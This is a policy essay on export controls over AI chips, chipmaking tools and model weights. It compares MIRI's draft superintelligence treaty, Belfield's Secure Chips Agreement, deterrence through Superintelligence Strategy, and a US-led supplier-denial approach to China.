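# Keeping advanced AI and chipmaking inside participating states: the case for controls beyond chips

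## Chips, chip factories and AI models: what can be withheld, and by whom

Export controls are government rules that forbid firms to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require them to get permission first. Since October 2022, the United States has used them, mainly against China, to limit who can build and run the most capable AI systems. The Netherlands and Japan have partly followed. Most of the effort has gone into controlling AI chips, which are processors built for training and running large AI models and usually sold for data centers. People who agree that access to the most capable AI should be limited disagree about whether withholding chips is enough, or whether governments should also withhold chipmaking technology and the models themselves. They also disagree about whether an excluded state would go without or build its own chip industry. In what follows, a participating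 state is one that belongs to the agreement or supplier group applying the restrictions, and every other state is an outside state.

A government can withhold three things: AI chips, the means of making them, and AI models. A recipient of AI chips can train and run models for as long as the chips last, but does not learn from them how to make more.

Chipmaking relies mostly on machines, along with design software, materials and engineers' knowledge. A state that has these can make new chips every year, even if its former suppliers object, though the machines need spare parts and servicing.

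An AI model is stored as a file of model weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it again. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Others keep the weights private and let customers send requests over a network. Even then, outsiders can reproduce some of the model's abilities through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A state that has obtained a model still needs chips to run it, so a shortage of chips limits how many users the model can serve and how much work it can do.

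### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip begins as a layout of billions of transistors, which engineers design with specialized software. American firms dominate this step. Analysts compare AI chip sales in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The unit is based on paper specifications, and real performance can differ. According to Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5 percent of the total for five big sellers. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000 and Amazon 221,000. Huawei, the only Chinese firm of the five, shipped 132,000, a little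 under 3 percent.

Nvidia and most of its rivals own no fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. They nearly always hire TSMC of Taiwan to make the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The leading AI chips use process generations that the industry labels 3 to 5 nanometers, and Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced fabrication at about 90 percent. For all contract chipmaking, including old and cheap chips, the market research firm Counterpoint Research put TSMC's share at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6 percent for Samsung of South Korea and 5 percent for China's SMIC.

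Inside the fab, a wafer passes repeatedly through the same few operations. Machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away part of the film along the pattern, and inspect the result. The printing, called lithography, largely determines how small the circuits can be. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest layers, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells the machines. An older method, immersion DUV, sends deep ultraviolet light through water and still prints most of the layers on every advanced chip. A fab without EUV can use immersion DUV to make advanced chips by patterning the same layer several times, which adds steps and chances for error.

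ASML has about 83 percent of the lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, and in 2025 it shipped 48 EUV and 131 immersion DUV machines. EUV machines are about the size of a bus, and few enough ship each year for a government to track each one. AI chips are much harder to track because they ship by the million and fit in a suitcase.

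Buyers have more choice of tools for the other operations. The investors' news site GuruFocus lists the industry's giants as ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron and three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. China also has its own toolmakers.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic die. It consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three firms share the market. For the second quarter of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* put the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung at 50 and 33 percent and the American firm Micron at 18 percent (the total is 101 because of rounding). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15, so the ranking is not settled, but over that year no fourth firm took enough of the market to appear in the figures.

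The die and the memory are then mounted on a shared base that wires them together, a step known as advanced packaging. For this the customer returns to TSMC, whose process is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The logic die leaves the fab roughly sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships. Packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment, and the memory must be on hand by then. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI uses outside estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relays investors' estimates of capacity reaching 120,000 to 140,000 during 2026, with supply in June still about a fifth short of demand.

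Epoch AI also calculated that AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones and personal computers. Restricting HBM would therefore affect very little besides AI, whereas restricting advanced logic production would also affect phone makers.

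Assembly is the last step, and the one an outside state could most easily do for itself. Manufacturers mount the chips on boards, add power and cooling, and build servers and racks. Taiwanese firms lead again, including Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn and Inventec. TVBS News reports that Foxconn's chairman claims more than 40 percent of the AI server market, while Outlook Business' *Foxconn Eyes ‘High Double-Digit’ AI Server Growth; Focus on Production Capacity* puts the share at nearly 40 percent. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), of the research firm IDC, found that contract manufacturers selling directly to users took 53.2 percent of revenue from servers of all kinds in the last quarter of 2025, against 10.0 percent for Dell and 9.3 percent for Super Micro. China's IEIT Systems and Lenovo had about 4 percent each.

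No country has every step of chip production. The United States has most of the design and three of the five big toolmakers, and the Netherlands has lithography. South Korea makes most of the memory, Taiwan does the fabrication, packaging and much of the assembly, and Japan makes a large share of the remaining tools. Because a chip needs every step, one government can in principle stop production by withholding something that only its own firms sell, as the Dutch could with EUV machines. Where firms in two or three countries sell substitutes, as with etching tools or HBM, all of those governments have to withhold them, or the buyer will go to a country that doesn't.

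### Stock and flow

A state's computing power depends on its stock of working chips and the flow of new chips it adds each year. Selling it chips raises the stock once, while selling it chipmaking tools raises the flow for as long as the factory using them runs.

Suppose every chip works for five years. One state owns 100,000 chips of evenly mixed ages and can get no more, so it loses 20,000 a year. Another state starts with no chips but has a fab that makes 40,000 a year.

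| End of year | State with 100,000 chips and no supply | State with no chips and a fab making 40,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 200,000 |

The state with the fab has more chips by the end of the second year. From the fifth year its stock stays at 200,000, because each year 40,000 old chips fail and 40,000 new ones replace them. In general, the stock settles at yearly output multiplied by chip lifetime. If the state without supply had bought all its chips on the same day, it would have kept the full 100,000 until the fifth year and then lost them together, but it would still have ended with none.

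Unlike the invented stocks, the world's actual stock of AI computing power is growing very fast. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. A state that got no new chips that year would have seen its share fall to a third of what it had been, even if none of its chips wore out. At that pace, even the state with the fab would lose share unless it made more chips each year or better ones. How long AI chips last is disputed, though it is at least several years, and the answer hardly affects shares. On Epoch AI's figures, the last two years of shipments would make up most of the world's stock even if no chip ever failed.

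So a cutoff works quickly if the aim is to keep a rival behind, since that depends on the rival's share. But it works slowly if the aim is to keep outside states below a fixed level of capability, because 100,000 chips can still train whatever they could before, and can train something better if training methods improve.

### What the law can reach

An export license is permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, grants or refuses these licenses. Under the rules, it reviews an application with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case with no presumption either way. A presumption of denial is close to a ban, although the Bureau can still grant the license.

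*Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes four things that can make a license necessary. The first is the item, if it is on a control list. The second is the buyer, if it is on the Entity List, a register of firms and institutions that the US government regards as working against its security or foreign policy. The third is the purpose, so even an unlisted part needs a license if it is going to a fab that makes advanced chips in China. The fourth is help that an American gives in person, such as servicing a machine in such a fab.

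The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in China never enters the United States, but it can require a license from Washington because TSMC uses American tools and software. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts how the Bureau applied the rule in 2020 to any firm that used US technology to make chips for Huawei. The December 2024 version covers foreign chipmaking tools that contain any US-origin chip. It treats any chip made with US machines as US-origin, and CSIS concludes that this includes effectively every chip in the world. No allied government has a comparable power.

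A deemed export is a release of controlled technology to a foreign national, which US law treats as an export even inside the country. If an engineer from an outside state reads the controlled recipe for a manufacturing process in a California office, the employer has exported it. The nearest case for AI models is the June 2026 order to the American developer Anthropic. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the order as covering foreign nationals living in the United States.

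Remote access means using chips or models in another country over a network. A company in an outside state can rent time on a data center abroad, send in its data and collect a trained model without any hardware crossing a border. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, lists cloud computing among the areas into which US controls have spread, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires licenses for chips bound for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The US government can also give orders to American companies wherever they keep their machines. Epoch AI estimates that five of these companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024.

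### The controls from 2022 to January 2025

Before 2022, Washington mostly targeted particular firms, above all Huawei, but the rules of October 7, 2022 applied to China as a whole. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), they were meant to restrict China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips". The rules covered purchases of Nvidia's A100 and H100. They also required licenses for listed chipmaking tools, for anything else bound for Chinese production of logic chips at 16 nanometers or below (with similar thresholds for memory), and for Americans to help with such production. The policy has therefore covered tools from the start, and the open question is how far the restrictions on them should go.

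Nvidia redesigned its chips for China to fall below the threshold, selling the A800 and H800 with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. CSIS quotes the Bureau's own assessment that these chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 the Bureau changed the test to use total processing performance and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control as well. The next month Nvidia announced another set of chips for China, including the H20.

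American controls on chipmaking tools left an obvious gap as long as Dutch and Japanese firms could go on selling theirs. After negotiations with Washington, both governments acted in 2023, each under its own law. In June the Netherlands began requiring licenses to export certain advanced chipmaking tools, using an article of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan required licenses for 23 types of tool under a 1949 foreign trade act. CSIS warns against treating these measures as equal to the American ones. Neither country has anything like the foreign direct product rule, and neither has publicly blacklisted Chinese chip and AI firms as Washington has.

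On December 2, 2024, the Biden administration again tightened its controls on chipmaking. The purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), was to "further impair" China's capability to produce advanced chips. The law firm Thompson Hine counts new controls on 24 types of tool and three types of software, plus two new foreign direct product rules and 140 additions to the Entity List. The package also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China, the change that CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists first. The foreign direct product rule extended this restriction to the South Korean memory makers. The rules exempted countries whose own controls were similar to Washington's, which gave governments a reason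 to adopt such controls.

All of these measures dealt with China, but by 2024 officials were also worried about other countries, because Chinese firms could rent chips overseas or buy them through shell companies. Since 2023 Washington had also required licenses for chip exports to some other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, and had negotiated them one at a time. The Emirati company G42 got its Nvidia chips only after months of talks, in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as a partner. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, explains the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 as an attempt to replace such case-by-case negotiation with a standing system.

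The rule sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips without restriction. China, Russia, North Korea and other adversaries could expect to be refused. Most countries, including India and almost two dozen NATO members, fell in between, and each could import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double this cap by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. According to the White House fact sheet, orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips would not count against the cap, and a company in a middle-tier country that met the security standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years. Large cloud firms such as Amazon and Microsoft could earn blanket permission to build abroad if they kept at least half of their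 computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

The rule also introduced the first US controls on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. According to Winter-Levy, no existing model exceeded that threshold at the time. Open-weight models were exempt, and the threshold was to rise as they improved, presumably because there is little point in guarding a closed model that is no better than one anyone can download.

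The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally did so in November 2026, noting that the rule had "never been enforced". The rule is still the most detailed plan any government has published for rationing AI chips and closed weights by country, but it provides no evidence of whether such a plan works, because it was never tried.

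### Nonproliferation and arms control

The debate draws on two older ideas that writers on AI often confuse: nonproliferation, which keeps a technology from those who lack it, and arms control, which sets limits among those who have it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which nuclear goods need a license, practices nonproliferation. Under the New START treaty of 2010, an example of arms control, the United States and Russia each accepted a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

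Export controls are part of nonproliferation policy, and the international regimes behind most allied export laws grew out of efforts to limit weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, one of the broadest, states in its founding document that it will not be "directed against any state or group of states". The American chip controls depart from that tradition by naming a target and covering goods mostly for civilian use.

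The nonproliferation frame fits EUV machines well enough, since ASML sells them, China wants them, and governments can block the sales. It fits AI models less well. China already trains capable models of its own, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90 percent. Withholding chips and tools may slow China's work, but an agreed limit would require China to be a party, and China would presumably want the United States to accept a limit too. Members of a single agreement could cap their own training while also refusing supplies to outside states. As of January 2025, the United States had not tried to cap its own training. The AI Diffusion Rule capped the chips that could go to India but left American companies free to train models of any size at home.

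## The case for an agreement that gives access only to members

The most detailed plan for combining domestic limits with denying access to countries outside the agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen treaty articles with a commentary on each. They want governments to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. They think the halt could last decades.

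Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably want what people want, and that if anyone built one anyway, it would plausibly wipe out humanity, whichever country it came from. A pause by one country would then only change who builds one first. They guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't restrict other countries, the next developer might need a couple of years. The plan therefore has the two countries lead a coalition, invite all the others to join, and keep chips and chipmaking from any that refuse.

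Both would sit on an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing does not accept it as a state. The draft models this arrangement on nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way deal with the United States.

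### What participating states would give up

Participating states would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and could use only techniques from an approved list. Anyone could do smaller runs without approval. Existing models could stay in use, but developers could not train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

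The upper limit is a hundredth of the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have started to control model weights. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, including the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. They set them low because nobody can tell in advance what a model of a given size will be able to do, and because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. Because of these falling requirements, the agreement would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips and better ways of making them.

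To enforce the training limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The figure of 16 fits the training limits. An H100 can do about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations a second, and at half that speed, which is realistic, 16 of them do about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A small unmonitored cluster of that size would take a week to reach the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10<sup>24</sup>. At the same speed per chip, an outside state with 1,000 unmonitored H100s could reach the upper threshold in twelve days.

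### The rules for outside states

Article I lets only participating states own chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Article VI puts this into practice with presumptions like those American licensing officers already apply.

| Item | Sale to a participating state | Sale to an outside state |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
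| Tools for making AI chips | No presumption; the United States and China must both agree | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and the tools for making them | No restriction | Only with authorization and tracking |

The last row covers every chip at 28 nanometers or finer, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so an outside state would need the coalition's permission to import much of its everyday electronics.

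Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the fabs that make its logic die and high-bandwidth memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to the data center. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly production, so that no state accumulates enough chips to leave the agreement and quickly try to build superintelligence.

Under Article VIII, which covers people and know-how, participating states must not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or supply it with chips or tools. In the commentary's example, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and each of the three governments would have to stop its part. The restricted list also includes advances in making AI chips. If the technical body classed these as prohibited, an engineer could not legally help an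 outside state develop a new manufacturing process.

The draft is much looser about models. It has no article on exporting weights, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using open-weight models already released. Outside states could still use the coalition's models over a network and rent chips in participating states, where inspectors would check that they were not training anything illegal. The commentary mentions bans on both as options. This leniency rests on a judgment from August 2025 that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since. Once a model can do a good part of AI research, an outside state that rents access to it gets research help from the coalition, and the optional bans start to look necessary.

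Article XII covers enforcement against any state or group that works toward superintelligence anyway. It starts with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, or if there is no time for them, any participating state may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and attacking data centers. The other participating states promise not to retaliate.

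A state may leave the agreement on 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking tools, and afterward it faces the same enforcement as any other outside state. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for exit terms this strict. They admit that North Korea left the NPT and went on building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. For governments that want more assurance, they suggest that the United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently shuts off the other's clusters.

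### Why tools would be harder to buy than chips

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same sales rules. Chip sales between participating states have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking tools do not. The notes to the article on production explain that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce them for many. The main concern is that a country could join, build up a chip industry with the coalition's tools, and then withdraw.

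The exit terms are supposed to guard against this by requiring a departing state to give up its tools, but a state that has decided to break with the coalition may not comply. Its refusal matters less if it has fewer tools by then.

The two drafts differ on who decides whether a sale of chipmaking tools can go ahead. Both call for an assessment of the risk that the buyer will divert the tools or withdraw from the agreement. The companion treaty has a 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and most of the council's decisions need only a majority. The MIRI draft requires the consent of both the United States and China. As written, this requirement applies to sales within a country as well as between countries, so China could block an American toolmaker from supplying an American fab, and the United States could block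 a Chinese toolmaker from supplying SMIC.

That would make it hard for either country to prepare a breakout. Under the deal, China could buy the AI chips that Washington now withholds, but Washington would decide how far China's chip industry could grow. The United States would give up its lead in AI and let Beijing veto new equipment for chip factories on American soil. Neither draft explains why a government would accept these terms if it were not already very worried about superintelligence.

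### What an outside state could still do

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, has also listed how a state could damage the agreement by staying out.

A country outside the agreement could race ahead. The team replies that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly the whole chip supply, and that old chips outside it would wear out or become obsolete. The coalition's control of supply is hard to dispute, because so few countries have any part in the supply chain. But old chips would lose their usefulness slowly, while the agreement sets a fixed limit on capability. The team seems to recognize this, because it calls it vital that every country with very large numbers of chips join, through inducements if possible and under sanctions if not. It also concedes that if participating states found a serious project outside the agreement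 and doubted they could stop it, some might leave and join the race.

An outside state could also host work that a participating state wants to hide. The MIRI Technical Governance Team relies on the no-assistance rule, interviews with researchers, auditors inside selected organizations, and asylum for whistleblowers to counter this. These measures have a fair chance of exposing a project with hundreds of staff and thousands of chips. They would be less likely to expose a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware, a case that Scher and colleagues themselves raise.

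Countries outside the agreement could also recruit researchers from member states. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is few enough to keep track of, but it also means that a few emigrants could make a large difference to a country with no such experts. Scher and colleagues would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from traveling to such countries, and would make them liable to arrest if they did banned research there. They would also pay former AI developers to work on something safer. Payment looks like the better tool, since the threat of arrest gives researchers who have already left a reason never to come back.

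Companies in outside states would not face inspections or training limits, so they might sell better or cheaper AI services. Companies in countries considering membership would then lobby against joining. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that participating states ban imports of those services and let new members use the coalition's computing clusters. An import ban protects companies only in participating states' markets, which is a serious weakness until most countries have joined.

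The cost of monitoring outside states follows the same pattern. Even harmless states need monitoring, and the expense burdens small countries most, so the team wants the founding states to pay for most of it at the start. Nearly all of the replies get stronger as the coalition grows. The team accepts that, until then, cautious states will slow down while reckless ones keep going.

### Two other designs

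The MIRI plan requires China to join from the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an agreement that could begin without China. The NPT restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that comply with IAEA safeguards. Similarly, under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, an International AI Agency would set safeguards for developing the most advanced AI, and participating states would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met them. A country that didn't meet the safeguards could become eligible again by changing its rules.

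Under this design, governments would assess large training runs and stop only the excessively risky ones, with no general halt. The controls would also be narrower than MIRI's, covering the best AI chips and the very advanced equipment for making them, but not phone or laptop chips. Belfield argues that the threat of losing access would work because new generations of chips come out so quickly that nobody can stockpile enough to stay competitive. That is a good argument if the aim is to keep a state away from the frontier, but it gives much less support to MIRI's fixed limit.

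Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. Governments could start with a registry of advanced chips, which would need reports from as few as six companies. Later they could add records of who holds each chip, random audits, and hardware that reveals a chip's rough location by how long the chip takes to answer a coded query. In the last stage, they would refuse sales to countries outside the safeguards.

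China would probably start outside the agreement because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to existing export controls, and American fears of espionage. Belfield acknowledges the drawbacks. Excluded countries would have reasons to smuggle chips, find ways to train with fewer of them, and build their own supply chains. The agreement would also invite a complaint often made about the NPT, that it divides the world into states that are allowed to have a technology and states that are not, and Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates might resent it. In the agreement's defense, American export controls already create these incentives and offer China no way to regain access. But an offer of admission would change China's behavior only if Beijing believed it, and the United States and its allies would judge whether China qualified.

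*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence rather than a membership agreement. They expect the major powers to restrain each other through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that bids aggressively for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Each state would meanwhile use AI to build up its economy and military. Nonproliferation would be aimed at rogue actors, whom capable AI could help to hack computer systems or make biological weapons. Denying them that help would mean keeping both chips and model weights out of their hands.

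| Design | Who is outside | China's place | What happens to the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Any state that refuses to join | Co-leader | Participating states halt it |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Any state that does not meet the safeguards | Probably outside at first, with a way in | It continues under inspection |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Mainly rogue actors | A rival to deter | It continues, under threat of sabotage |

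What governments should withhold depends on who is outside the agreement. No terrorist group is going to build a fab, so controls on chipmaking tools do almost nothing against one, but leaked model weights could be a disaster. A middle-sized country without a chip industry needs to import either chips or tools, and a coalition that included China could refuse it both. China already has its own engineers, money and factories, so if it is the outside state, the controls on tools matter most and have to hold for many years.

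### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, replies that many policies lack political will until it suddenly appears, and that a near miss or a surge of public concern could create it quickly. That may be right, but the same could have been said of policies that were never adopted.

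The more useful part of the reply proposes a series of smaller steps. First, the two governments would jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. Then they would open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after taking these steps, and other countries would join later.

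In 2026 the two governments took something like the first of these steps. President Trump and President Xi had discussed AI guardrails earlier that year, but Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that they had signed nothing and that the AI chips Washington had licensed for China were still not moving. When they met in Washington in September, they agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

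Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work.

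The incident channel resembles one item in MIRI's second step, and the military understanding resembles the joint promise in the first. None of the reported results includes counting chips or limiting training runs. The two countries are still opponents on chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes left open, and BigGo Finance notes that Washington tightened its restrictions just before the meeting. The MIRI agreement would have the United States approve most chip sales to China, but American policy in late 2026 was moving in the opposite direction.

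### The danger of enforcing it by force

An agreement that permits attacks on data centers could start the kind of war it is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues answer that states already act this way. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that written rules make misuse less likely and make the threat clear enough that governments will seldom have to carry it out. An attacking state would have to name its targets in public and say what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory or change a regime.

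The safeguards are weaker than they look. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterward, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The companion treaty's 15-seat council could outvote them. The promise not to treat an attack as aggression binds only the states that signed it, and the most likely target is a state that did not sign. The precedents also concern a country without nuclear weapons, so they are a poor guide to bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed outside state, or in the United States or China after either had left the agreement.

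Whether Article XII adds to the danger depends on what governments would do without it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance even without an agreement. If they are right, inspections would prevent some attacks by showing that a suspicious data center was harmless. But if most governments would otherwise do nothing while a rival built superintelligence, Article XII gives them a new reason to fight.

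### How much risk would justify it

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the agreement, and that many experts put the chance at around that level. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is a large share, but most respondents gave a lower figure, and all were guessing about a technology that did not exist.

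Scher and colleagues list most of the agreement's drawbacks: lost benefits from better AI, losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, and secrets that might leak through inspections. They also grant that a repressive government could abuse the power to monitor researchers and data centers, though they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

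The agreement's value depends on how much risk it would remove. Suppose it has an even chance of working and would remove the whole risk of extinction if it did. For someone who puts that risk at 10 percent, the expected reduction is 5 percentage points, which would justify enormous sacrifices. For someone who puts it at 0.1 percent, the expected reduction is only 0.05 points, and a small added chance of war between nuclear powers could easily cancel that.

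Scher and colleagues point out that people who doubt the extinction argument may still want a halt because they fear mass unemployment, misuse or a breakdown of nuclear deterrence. Those fears are reasonable, but most would justify a much looser limit than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The sales rules do not depend on the limit. Governments could allow far larger training runs and still sell chips only to states that accept inspection, which is close to what Belfield proposes. But a lower estimate of the risk does weaken the case for including China. Washington has much less reason to give up its lead and sell China the chips to catch up unless superintelligence is likely to kill everyone no matter who builds it.

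## The case for a supplier group that keeps China behind

Others want the United States and the allied countries that make chipmaking tools to keep China behind in AI for as long as they can, by withholding chips and tools without offering China a deal. Believing that the country with the best AI, and the most of it, will have the stronger army and economy is enough to support this policy, even for people who don't believe that superintelligence could kill everyone.

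Three conservative groups, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, made this case in a 2026 letter to US House leaders. They described advanced chips as the key technology behind AI development, cyberwarfare and the modernization of armies and economies, and warned that China was exploiting gaps in the controls on chips and tools.

The argument holds even if Chinese models are as good as American ones, because the country with more chips can run more copies to write software, design weapons or look for vulnerabilities in an enemy's networks.

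### One machine, many chips

A rough calculation shows why supporters care so much about tools. A modern immersion DUV machine can print more than 200 wafers an hour. If it averages 200 and runs 70 percent of the time, it makes about 1.2 million exposures a year. If each wafer of advanced chips needs 40 exposures, that is enough for about 30,000 wafers. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI dies. If only 20 of them work, the yearly output is still 600,000 dies, 12 times the 50,000 chips that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let most countries import through 2027. The machine may run for well over ten years.

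This attributes a whole factory's output to one machine. The dies would also be slower than Nvidia's and would still need high-bandwidth memory. Even so, licensing one machine can matter more than licensing a large shipment of chips.

Supporters of denial want to cut off China's toolmakers as well as its fabs, because a part sold to a Chinese toolmaker helps it build machines that each make chips for years.

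The supplier group can be small. China has never been able to buy EUV machines, so its advanced chips depend on immersion DUV machines, and the only established sellers of those are ASML and Japan's Nikon. If the Dutch and Japanese governments both block sales, China has to rely on the machines it has or build its own.

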